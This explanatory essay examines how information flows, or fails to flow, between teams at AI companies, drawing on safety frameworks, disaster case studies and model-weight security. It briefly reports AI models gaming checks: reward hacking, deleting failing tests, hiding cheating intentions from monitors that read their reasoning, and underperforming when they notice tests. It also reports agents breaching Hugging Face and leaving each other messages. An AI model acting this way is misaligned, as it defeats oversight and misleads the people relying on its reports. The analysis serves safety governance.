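# Internal information flow and organisational structure in AI companies, and their effect on safety

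## How AI companies are organised and what information has to move

At companies that build large AI models, one group gathers data and trains the model, while others test it, secure it, sell it and handle what happens after its release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) all work roughly this way. Each team learns things that other teams need to know, and some of that information bears on whether the model is safe to use. A *silo* is a team or unit whose knowledge does not routinely reach the other teams that need it.

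### One model, from training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Dividing these stages further shows where one team hands over to another.

Building a model starts with pretraining, in which engineers train a network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents and code. This produces the *model weights*, the numbers learned in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. The pretraining team knows what went into the collection, what it filtered out, and where the training run had problems. Evaluators need part of that information, because a test score means little if the training data included the questions. Specialists in biological risk need to know whether the team removed the virology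 papers.

A post-training team then turns the raw network into an assistant. It trains the network on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks, a scoring program grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Models often find ways to satisfy the scorer without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. OpenAI described it as a common problem in the technical report it published after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, in July 2026. Evaluators need to know which scorers the model has learned to fool, and security engineers need to know what it tried inside its sandbox, the isolated environment where it trains. The people who run monitoring need to know about changes to the training recipe. Their monitors work partly by reading the model's written-out reasoning, and a model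 that leaves an intention to cheat out of that reasoning is harder to catch. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and evaluators run such tests both during and after training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on the company's newest frontier model, gives an idea of the range: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and whether the model notices a test and underperforms on purpose. At OpenAI, the preparedness team has had the job of identifying and quantifying potential catastrophic risks, as OpenAI (2025) described it in an update on its voluntary commitments. (The Financial Times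 reported that the company disbanded the team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.)

Evaluators rarely report a plain yes or no. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may turn out to do. It also warns that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that a high score on them does not prove the model has it. Whoever passes on the score has to include these caveats, because an executive who receives only the number may mistake a lower bound for an upper bound.

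The results go to the people who build safeguards, to whoever decides on release, and to the security team, because a more dangerous model needs stronger security. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Google raised its security level for three types of dangerous capability. OpenAI's list of controls includes encryption of the weights, approval by more than one person, detailed logs, and screening of staff against *insider threat*, the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or misuses information. Security staff learn who has been trying to access what, and they also need to hear which experiments run with safeguards off. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity evaluations that way to measure the models' full capabilities.

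Employees then begin to use the model for their own work, often before customers can. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's November 2026 policy, reports that staff at this stage can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, which raises the risk. Knowledge of the model's behaviour is now scattered across the company. Any engineer may be the first to see the model get around a restriction, and may not think of it as a safety matter. OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that cuts off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. That speed is useful only if *escalation*, which means passing a concern to someone with the authority to act on it, is also quick.

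After a model is released, evidence about it comes from outside the company. OpenAI's platform safety teams write the usage policies, monitor the model's behaviour in production, act against abusers, and pass what they learn to the safety teams upstream. Reports may also come from users, regulators or the press. This information moves from the people who deal with the public back to the people who train models, and much of its value is for the next model rather than the current one.

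### Four kinds of information

Much of the information that moves between these teams is sensitive. One way to handle it is *need-to-know*, the rule that people receive only the information their task requires. Another is to let nearly everyone read nearly everything. The harm wide sharing can do depends on the information.

Information about **how the model is built** covers the weights, the data and *algorithmic secrets*, which are unpublished knowledge of how a model is designed and trained. The danger is that a rival company or a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights and run the model, or steal the methods and build its own.

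**What the model did in tests.** A detailed account of how a model helped with work on a pathogen may help someone do that work. Sharing test details widely can also spoil the test. A training team that knows the questions may train towards them, perhaps without meaning to, and if questions leak into the training data, the next score is worthless. Models can already notice that they are being tested. The commentator thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, concluded from Google's report that Argon's awareness of evaluation is much higher than before. A company that lets its models read internal messages therefore also has to consider what they could learn about the tests.

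A **post-mortem** is a written account of what happened in a failure and why. If it circulates early, it may describe a vulnerability that nobody has fixed. It can also become evidence in a lawsuit. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face intrusion one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company's lawyers therefore have reason to limit a post-mortem's circulation, but engineers who run similar systems want to read it the same day.

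Widely sharing the name of an employee who raised an objection endangers that employee more than the company. A manager may punish the objector, and colleagues who notice will keep quiet next time. The substance of an objection can usually be shared more widely than the objector's name. Anthropic gives its employees an emergency alert system for harmful uses, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its safety policy.

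One document often contains several of these kinds of information, so a company has to cut the text or limit who reads it. Anthropic does some of both with its Risk Reports, which cover the dangers its models pose. It writes one every three to six months under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for catastrophic risk. At least 200 employees receive the full text, staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal cuts, and the public gets a redacted one. Anthropic expects the readers of the full text to object if the cuts leave outsiders unable to judge the report's conclusions.

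### Who decides

*Decision rights* are the stated authority to make a particular decision, such as stopping a test or blocking a release. A warning that reaches every relevant expert may still have no effect if none of them has that authority.

OpenAI's main internal reviewer is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends what safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The November 2026 policy keeps both bodies but describes their roles loosely. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. For European purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited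 also has an oversight role. These arrangements may change again, since OpenAI began rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Anthropic gives its safety official more formal authority. Subject experts draft the Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Those two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. The published procedure has no tie-break if they disagree. Afterwards they send the decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint directors. Including the criticism lets the board see what the drafters' colleagues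 thought was weak.

Anthropic's board and Trust normally learn of a decision after the two officers have made it. But when the case for a model relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that the model adds little danger beyond what other developers' systems already pose, the board and the Trust must approve the report. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the Trust power to request an outside review and to approve the choice of reviewers. Outside review is compulsory only for a heavily redacted report on a "highly capable" model, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes that threshold as a very high bar.

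Under the same policy, employees can report a suspected breach to at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. If the complaint concerns that officer, employees must be able to report it to a board member. The board gets a quarterly account of all such reports, including those that investigators could not substantiate.

Google divides the work among more bodies. In April 2025 Google DeepMind described a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects against the company's AI principles, and an AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, which recommends safety measures for the most advanced systems. Before releasing Gemini 4 Argon, Google ran evaluations, human and automated test attacks, and ethics and safety reviews. It reported that the test attacks had met its "required launch thresholds", a phrase that thezvi,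 who summarised the documents, did not find reassuring. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google has also been moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs division.

Outsiders have recently joined the reviewers. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that study AI systems: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assignment, their staff may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the researchers responsible. The terms restrict what the organisations can disclose. According to the terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can,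 however, tell readers when OpenAI has declined to attest.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that AI developers' published safety rules often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. It scored the rules of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score on risk governance was 20%, although a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 75%. Only Anthropic described anything like an executive risk officer in detail, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure what companies had written down, not what they did, and they predate the 2026 rules at Anthropic and OpenAI.

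### Three explanations of a failure

Suppose an evaluator finds that a new coding model sometimes deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug, and the company ships the model anyway. Perhaps the finding stayed in one team's chat channel and was *not passed on* to anyone with authority over the release. Perhaps the people at the release meeting saw it but *misjudged* it as a quirk of the test. Or perhaps they understood it well enough but *overrode* it because they decided the launch date mattered more.

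These three failures look the same from outside but need different fixes. A better reporting channel helps when nobody passed the finding on. It does little when people saw the finding but misread it, because they need expertise, time, or a clearer explanation of what the score means. If executives understood a warning and overrode it, more information will not help much, and the fix has to change who decides or the consequences decision-makers face.

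Distinguishing between these explanations requires records of who received the finding and when, what they wrote about it at the time, and what reasons they gave for going ahead. Memory is a poor substitute, partly because the people involved have a stake in the answer. Executives would usually rather be thought uninformed than reckless, and a staff member who raised an alarm may be sure that the recipients understood it. More than one explanation can also apply to the same case. In OpenAI's account of the July 2026 intrusion, one internal team had seen agents leaving each other messages weeks beforehand, but the significance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response.

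People disagree about how widely a company should share information and where its safety staff should sit to reduce such failures. Advocates of wide sharing argue that a danger is most likely to reach someone who recognises it when most employees can read most things. Advocates of restriction argue that each additional reader increases the risk of a leak or theft, so people should know only what their own work requires. Some people want a *separate safety function*, whose staff assess risk and report outside the line of management that builds and ships the model, so that nobody responsible for a launch can silence them. Others prefer *embedded safety staff*, who work inside research or product teams and report through them, because they think staff outside those teams hear about problems late. A company can combine these approaches, for instance by embedding its safety staff while restricting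 knowledge of its training methods to a few people.

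## The case for sharing information widely inside the company

Advocates of wide sharing draw on the study of industrial accidents. Before many disasters, people in the organisation knew the facts that would have revealed the danger, but no one person knew enough of them to recognise it.

### How warnings scatter

The sociologist Barry Turner developed this idea from public inquiry records. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) compares three disasters, including the 1966 collapse of a coal-waste tip onto a school in the Welsh village of Aberfan. Each had a long *incubation period*, during which events piled up that did not fit the organisation's beliefs about its hazards. People overlooked these events or explained them away until something happened that they could not dismiss, and by then it was too late to prevent the harm.

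In Turner's cases, officials held rigid beliefs about where danger came from and neglected complaints from outsiders. Sometimes people focused on a visible problem, which Turner called a "decoy", and thought they were dealing with the hazard while a different one grew. The relevant facts were spread across different groups, and each group's share could look harmless on its own.

Turner defined a disaster partly by the surprise people feel when precautions they had accepted as adequate collapse. *A incubação dos desastres*, a set of Portuguese course slides on his theory, pairs this definition with his observation that some parts of a society know far more about a risk than others. An event can therefore surprise the people in charge but not everyone who lived or worked near the hazard. The essay *Disaster Incubation* stresses that Turner saw cognitive and social causes interacting. This makes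 it harder to distinguish a warning that nobody passed on from one that somebody misjudged, because people often misjudge one fact when they lack another that a different team holds.

Turner worked backwards from disasters, which makes the missing connection look more obvious than it was. The people involved had to pick out the few facts that mattered from hundreds that led nowhere, without an inquiry's hindsight. He also had no comparison group of organisations whose knowledge was equally scattered but that never had a disaster. Case histories like his can show how a failure happens, but not how much wider sharing would reduce the risk. Researchers have tried to measure this in software projects and team experiments.

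In her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the American sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that facts scatter because the division of labour and the hierarchy hide information without anyone intending it. She called this *structural secrecy*. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her book, explains that NASA's structure kept anyone from putting all the information together.

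When a team specialises in one component for years, it learns things that other teams cannot observe and develops its own terms for them. Outsiders may receive the team's reports and still not understand them. For example, an AI evaluator might report that a model "sandbagged" to a product manager who doesn't know that this means it underperformed on purpose.

The team then reports upwards, and each level shortens the report for a reader with less time. An engineer's forty pages become a manager's two pages and then one line in a director's table. Doubts are tempting to cut because they take the most explaining. Even if nobody lies, "probably safe, on the basis of four tests" can become "safe" by the time it reaches an executive.

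Large organisations try to compensate with rules about who receives what, such as distribution lists, standard forms and reporting thresholds. These rules work reasonably well for anticipated problems. But a fault that involves two departments in an unexpected way may fit neither department's form, and the person who needs to hear about it may not be on any distribution list. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a note on Vaughan's book from a US patient-safety site, adds that groups inside NASA also tended towards secrecy, which left information even more dispersed.

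According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan later wrote most of a chapter of the official report on the 2003 loss of a second shuttle, Columbia. Structural secrecy does not explain everything that went wrong at NASA. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts how managers overruled engineers who had warned them about the cold before the Challenger launch. But hiring honest and careful people will not remove structural secrecy where it does operate, so advocates of wide sharing conclude that a company has to build such sharing deliberately.

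### General Motors' ignition switch

General Motors (GM) took about a decade to recall the Chevrolet Cobalt and other cars with a defective ignition switch. In 2014, members of Congress linked the switch to more than a dozen deaths. GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former US Attorney, to find out why the recall took so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected 41 million documents.

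The ignition switch turned so easily that a driver's knee or a heavy key ring could move the key from "Run" to "Accessory" while the car was moving. The engine would then stall, the driver would lose power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not deploy in a crash. One engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, had approved the switch even though it fell well below GM's specification. The people who later investigated the Cobalt did not learn this until 2013.

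GM's engineers knew about the stalls from the start of production. But the engineers who investigated them in 2004 and 2005 did not know that turning the key to Accessory disabled the airbags, as Valukas (2014) told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*. They therefore classed the fault as a matter of customer convenience, which GM Authority (2014), quoting his report, explained as "something annoying but not particularly problematic". Because of that classification, committees debated whether each possible repair was worth its cost, which they would have had much less reason to do with a safety defect. A redesigned key that would have reduced the problem was delayed until 2009, partly because of a dispute with a supplier.

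GM did have a committee of engineers from across the vehicle whose purpose was to notice when a problem in one system affected another, according to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014). In March 2005 the committee received a presentation with two possible "Best Solutions" to the stalling, neither of which improved the switch. The engineers working on the stalls still did not learn about the airbags. This is evidence against the view that GM only needed to bring its specialists together. A committee with the right members can still discuss only the problem on its agenda, which in this case was a key that annoyed drivers.

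The airbag failures came to a different group. In March 2007 staff of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, mentioned to GM that airbags in Cobalts were not deploying. GM (2014) told Congress that its Product Investigations unit reviewed the claims within a month. The unit decided not to pursue the issue. John Sprague, an engineer who worked with the company's liability lawyers, took over tracking the crashes and kept a chart of them. In sworn testimony printed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), Valukas described the period until 2009 as a hiatus in which GM only gathered information.

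One group therefore knew that the key slipped, and another knew that the airbags failed. According to the chairman of the House hearing, GM did not work out until 2009 that the airbags were connected to the car's power mode, which the key controls. But GM's own databases already contained information about the faulty switch, and Valukas criticised the airbag investigators for failing to use them.

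The best evidence that the scattered facts would have been enough comes from a state trooper named Young, who investigated a fatal Cobalt crash. He found five complaints to the regulator about Cobalts stalling on the road, and in three of them drivers said their legs had touched the ignition or the key chain. He also found GM's bulletin to dealers about the switch. From these he concluded that the key had slipped into Accessory and disabled the airbags. A team from Indiana University reached the same conclusion in 2007. Young had no access to GM's engineers and used only material that was public or available to dealers. GM had an electronic copy of his report in its files in 2007, but no engineer investigating the switches remembered seeing it before 2014, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

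In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch without giving it a new part number, which made the problem harder to diagnose. Investigators later saw that the accident data for cars from model year 2008 onwards differed sharply from the data for older ones. They could not understand why, because according to the records all the cars had the same switch. Fortune (2014) reported that a safety engineer asked DeGiorgio directly in 2009 whether the switch had changed, and he said there had been no relevant change. Valukas concluded that "had others known, the recall would have happened sooner." In 2013 an expert working for a victim's family took two switches apart and found the difference.

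Poor information sharing explains much less of what happened after 2011. By then GM staff knew that there was a pattern of airbag failures and that the switch might be the cause, and the company's outside lawyers had warned that it might face punitive damages for its delay. The investigation still drifted, and after the 2013 discovery GM took another ten months to recall the Cobalt. A better database would probably not have saved much time, because people had the information and did not act on it urgently.

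Some critics think this was true much earlier. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote to Valukas that he had left out material showing that GM's top management considered stalling a safety defect. Its director, Clarence Ditlow, argued in Time that stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls across the industry between 1966 and 2013. If stalling was dangerous enough to require a recall, GM did not need to know about the airbags in order to act. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reported that the word "stall" appeared in a draft of the December 2005 bulletin to dealers but not in the final text. It also described employees' practice of avoiding words that might draw the regulator's attention. Unlike the specialised language Vaughan describes, which hides things by accident, this practice was meant to hide them.

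Blaming silos also suits a company's leaders, because it lets them say they did not know about a problem. Pro Rhetoric's *A Fundamental Failure* reprints a speech in which Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, told employees that the company had operated in silos. Valukas said under oath that senior leaders went years without knowing of the switch's safety problems, but GM had commissioned his investigation and he finished it in about 70 days. ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, called the result "substantial, but not necessarily authoritative". Valukas's account of what the stall engineers failed to understand fits the way they treated the repair as a question of cost. GM's behaviour after 2011 makes it less certain that the company would have issued a prompt recall if the engineers had understood.

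### The argument applied to AI companies

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, director of the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, and two co-authors made a related argument about AI. They think an AI company could cause a catastrophe by accident, even without malicious employees or pressure from rivals. Nuclear reactors still have accidents, although engineers understand them far better than anyone understands large AI models. Developers cannot fully explain how their models work, new abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, and serious flaws in a technology sometimes take years to come to light. This means an AI company cannot list its hazards in advance, so it cannot reliably predict which employees will need which information.

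Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend the habits of *high-reliability organisations*, which run hazardous systems such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control with few serious accidents. Their staff report mistakes and near misses, discuss them without fear of punishment, and study small anomalies in case they point to a larger problem. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not consider this a complete solution for AI. They also want AI companies to have very strong information security, so the open discussion of problems they recommend does not mean giving everyone access to everything.

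Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, has argued that it would be dangerous to train the most advanced AI in secret. He expects companies to use their strongest systems internally before the public knows what those systems can do. Fear of rivals and spies gives a company reason to tell few of its own employees. A small group would then decide whether the system was trustworthy. Its members would work closely together, depend on the same executives and want the project to succeed, so they might talk themselves into a comfortable reading of an ambiguous result. A larger group, including scientists outside the company, would be more likely to contain someone who disagreed. (Kokotajlo also objects that secrecy would give a few people enormous power, but that is a separate argument from the one about noticing errors.)

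Extra readers help most when they bring different knowledge or interests. A hundred more employees with the same training and shares in the company may repeat the small group's mistake, which is one reason Kokotajlo wants disclosure to outsiders as well. But a single reader who knows the relevant fact can spot some hazards. At the wartime uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, secrecy left staff unaware that storing too much enriched material together could start a chain reaction.

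A more practical worry is that safety teams may be small compared with the rest of the company. Suppose only ten employees take seriously the idea that the company might lose control of its models. If they can read other teams' code, logs and experiment records, they can audit the risky work themselves. Otherwise, they must persuade someone on each team doing risky work to audit it for them. That person has other work to do, may not know what to look for, and reports to the manager whose project is being audited.

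This arrangement can arise without an executive ordering it, because information tends to flow badly in any fast-moving company with more than a thousand employees unless people work to improve it. Automation might make this worse. If AI systems did most of a company's research, it could run its most important project with a handful of trusted people, and the safety team might not know the project existed. Without wide access to information, the ten employees may not find out what they should try to stop, although access would not give them the power to stop it.

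### Too many messages

One objection is that nobody can read everything. A company with *n* teams has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links between teams, so going from ten teams to twenty more than quadruples the links, from 45 to 190. If each of twenty teams sent every other team a weekly update, they would produce 380 messages a week, and each team would have nineteen to read on top of its own work. A team could easily miss a serious warning in one of them.

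Something like this happened at GM, where a handful of engineers in other departments had received copies of emails describing the changed switch, although DeGiorgio kept quiet about it. GM had formally shared the most important fact in the case, but the engineers seem not to have processed it, according to a footnote in Valukas's report cited by Insurance Journal (2014). Vaughan also noticed that rules guaranteeing wide distribution can give administrators more paper than they will ever read.

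NHTSA had even more to read, as its defects office received roughly 330 complaints a day. It set about 90% of them aside after an initial screening. Screeners were supposed to search for similar complaints, but half told government auditors that they did not do so consistently, according to Automotive Fleet. GM had sent the agency Young's report, but the office overlooked it. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) also blamed the regulator for missed opportunities to identify the defect. NHTSA was separate from GM and had no reason to protect the car, but it still failed to use the connecting evidence it had.

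Advocates of wide sharing can reply that people can find information when they need it without everything being sent to everyone. Twenty teams that write to one shared record need twenty connections, instead of the 190 needed to link every pair of teams, and nobody has to read an entry until it becomes relevant. A new part number would have worked this way at GM. An investigator puzzled by the accident data could have looked up the switch and seen that it had changed, without DeGiorgio having to email anyone.

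Sharing information widely works only if the records are easy to search. Carmakers reported early signs of defects to NHTSA under 23 broad categories, and warnings about the ignition switch ended up under "engine", "airbags" and "other". A person looking in only one category would have seen a fraction of the pattern. AI companies could similarly scatter a warning if one team filed a model's odd behaviour as a security incident, another as a training bug and a third as a customer complaint.

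Someone also has to search the information that is shared. Young's report sat in GM's files for seven years, and the airbag investigators had databases they did not use. After the scandal, GM appointed a vice president for vehicle safety, assigned a senior lawyer to speed up information sharing, added 35 safety investigators, and set up a programme for employees to report safety concerns. An AI company could similarly require its training team to log every change to a model under a new version name, and require evaluators who get a strange result to check that log and past incident reports before dismissing the result as a quirk of the test.

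## The case for limiting who knows what

A searchable record of every change to a model would be as useful to a thief as to an evaluator. This worries people who want AI companies to restrict information. Theft threatens safety as well as profit, because most of a developer's safeguards work only while the developer runs the model.

### What a thief gets

When customers use a model over the internet, the developer can refuse a request, watch for abuse, close an account or withdraw the model. Someone who has copied the weights can run the model on their own machines without these controls, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, concluded that a thief with the weights would need only the model's architecture, which they might infer from the weights, and computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand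 tokens (about 750 words). By comparison, OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million training GPT-4. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy. By RAND's count, the weights of at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a stolen weights file gives a thief one model, while a stolen algorithmic secret such as a training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Using the method still takes chips, data and skilled engineers, so a criminal gang would probably prefer the weights and a rival laboratory might prefer the method. Some methods need far fewer resources, however. For example, a small team could take a stolen technique for improving finished models and apply it to one that anybody can download.

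Theft could also make the victim less careful. A company well ahead of its rivals can delay a release for more testing and keep its lead, but once a rival has its methods, the same delay could lose it that lead.

This does not mean every method should stay secret. A technique that improves medical reasoning carries different risks from one that makes it easier to build a weapon. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods a company should protect, and describe the overall effect of spreading general improvements as highly contested.

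### Why the number of people matters

Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* people keep the secret for a year is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. With 50 people, that is about 5%. With 200, the minimum number of Anthropic employees who receive its full Risk Reports, it is 18%, and with 1,000 it is 63%. The risk also grows with time, so if 50 people have to keep a secret for five years, the chance of a leak is about 22%.

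The 0.1% figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the true rate well. The assumption of independence is wrong in several important ways.

People may leak for a shared reason, such as a round of layoffs, which could turn many employees against the company in the same month. If the average risk per person stays the same, shared causes lower the chance of at least one leak in a year below 63%, but they make several leaks at once more likely.

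The risk also varies from person to person. If ten of the 1,000 people each have a 10% chance of leaking and the other 990 have none, the average is still 0.1%, and the chance of a leak is about 65%. Cutting the list to 50 people at random would lower that to around 5%, but removing just those ten would eliminate it. This favours screening staff over simply shortening the list, although a company can rarely identify the ten in advance.

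Sharing a secret with fewer people may discourage leaking, because a leaker is easier to catch among 50 suspects than among 1,000. But a foreign intelligence service that knows only 50 people hold the secret can concentrate on them.

Finally, loyal employees can expose a secret without meaning to, because somebody can steal their laptops or passwords. Fortune (2024) reported that a suspected China-based group had posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed malware to OpenAI's staff. Such an attack needs only one employee to open the attachment, though OpenAI said this attempt failed.

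### RAND's advice and its security levels

For its 2024 study of how to secure AI model weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies. The study identified 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. A RAND newsletter highlighted steps companies could take immediately: giving fewer people access to the weights, setting up programmes against insider threats, and hiring outsiders to simulate an attack.

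Restricting access to weights disrupts less work than it might seem to, because most people who use a model never need to copy it. A company can let them run the model through an interface that does not release the weights. Evaluators can do most of their tests that way, although researchers who study the numbers inside a model may need more access. The weights of a leading model also take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice.

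Algorithmic secrets are much harder to protect. Some fit into a few sentences, and many engineers need them every day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the earlier work to these secrets by consulting 20 specialists, and identified 44 methods of attack. The specialists worried most about human intelligence, which includes bribing employees, planting job candidates and drawing secrets out of researchers in friendly conversation. Their main recommendation is to divide secrets among *compartments*, projects whose details only people on an approved list may discuss.

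The study keeps the five security levels that RAND devised in 2024. Each level corresponds to a more capable attacker than the one before, and from the second level up, the company also restricts more strictly who knows what.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | How the company limits knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Ordinary security, but any employee who logs in can read any team's methods |
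| 2 | A skilled individual with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it, mostly by custom |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a malicious employee | Formal compartments with approved lists, which software enforces |
| 4 | A state operation with 100 specialists, a year and up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, and approval by two people for the most sensitive material |
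| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion | Separate buildings and suppliers, and no staff who belong to more than one top compartment |

The study's second level includes both need-to-know sharing and protection for whistleblowers, so RAND does not treat limiting information as a reason to silence complaints. The burden on staff grows quickly at higher levels. At the fourth, a company would restrict employees' foreign travel and review their social media posts, and at the fifth it might require some of them to live on site. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes the SL5 Task Force, a group trying to turn the fifth level into a standard AI companies could adopt.

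These levels rest on expert judgement, because nobody has compared theft rates at companies that follow them with rates at companies that do not. The 20 specialists also included only one expert in AI safety and one in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge how a spy might get in than how much the new barriers would hinder a safety team. Even so, they disagreed about the stricter measures. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that the measures would be very disruptive, but they disagreed about whether protecting a company's secrets was worth that much disruption.

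### How a compartment works

In 2025, news reports described OpenAI using compartments, which some AI companies call "tented" projects. While developing o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, OpenAI allowed only selected, vetted employees to discuss the project, and only in some parts of the office. The company also kept critical systems offline, required fingerprint scans to enter certain rooms, and blocked unapproved outside internet connections.

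Under such rules, an engineer has to know whether a colleague is on the list before mentioning the project over lunch. Colleagues who aren't on the list may not know the project exists.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the system with an imaginary researcher, Dr Chen, who helps choose a company's training data. Another team has found a much cheaper way to train models, and she needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data. If the company has no compartments, a colleague might paste the full method into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen might download it to her laptop. An attacker who took over any one of their accounts would then get a method that saves hundreds of millions of dollars in computing.

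At the second level, Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the other team. The head of that team sends a summary that answers only her question. At the third level, the recipe belongs to a compartment codenamed ALPINE. The person in charge of ALPINE has to approve her request, and a researcher on its list then writes a summary that leaves out the recipe. Software records the transfer and raises an alert, because nobody has sent anything from ALPINE to Chen's compartment before. An employee who tried to collect secrets from several compartments would leave a trail of such requests.

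At the fourth level, Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her as the source if it leaked. At the fifth, she does not know who works in ALPINE. She sends her request through administrators, and the summary comes back on a removable drive while two people supervise. A spy who recruited her would learn almost nothing about the recipe.

The example favours compartments because Chen already knows what to ask. The GM engineers who investigated stalling cars would never have thought to request a summary about airbags. An AI safety researcher could be in the same position if a training team changed a scoring program that the researcher did not know existed.

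One remedy is to give a few safety staff access to every compartment. They could notice connections that the separate teams would miss, but they would also become the most valuable people in the company for a spy to recruit. Under RAND's fifth level, which is meant to protect against the most capable spies, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, so a company that follows it cannot have an auditor who sees everything.

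### Evidence that access was too wide at OpenAI

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees at a company-wide meeting that April, according to the New York Times account excerpted in OODA Loop's *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (2024). They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government.

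OpenAI later said that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. That limited the breach, but the hacker reportedly still took details about GPT-4. If so, every employee could read those details, which supports the argument for compartments.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote a memo in 2023 titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and sent it to members of the board after the breach. He argued that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He said the company had accused him of leaking other information, but that the real motive was political. Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* quotes OpenAI's reply that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that it disagreed with his description of its security. Whichever account is right,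 restricting more information gives managers more rules they can use to dismiss a critic.

More employees had similar concerns, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had been warning top executives and the board since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, so anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub.

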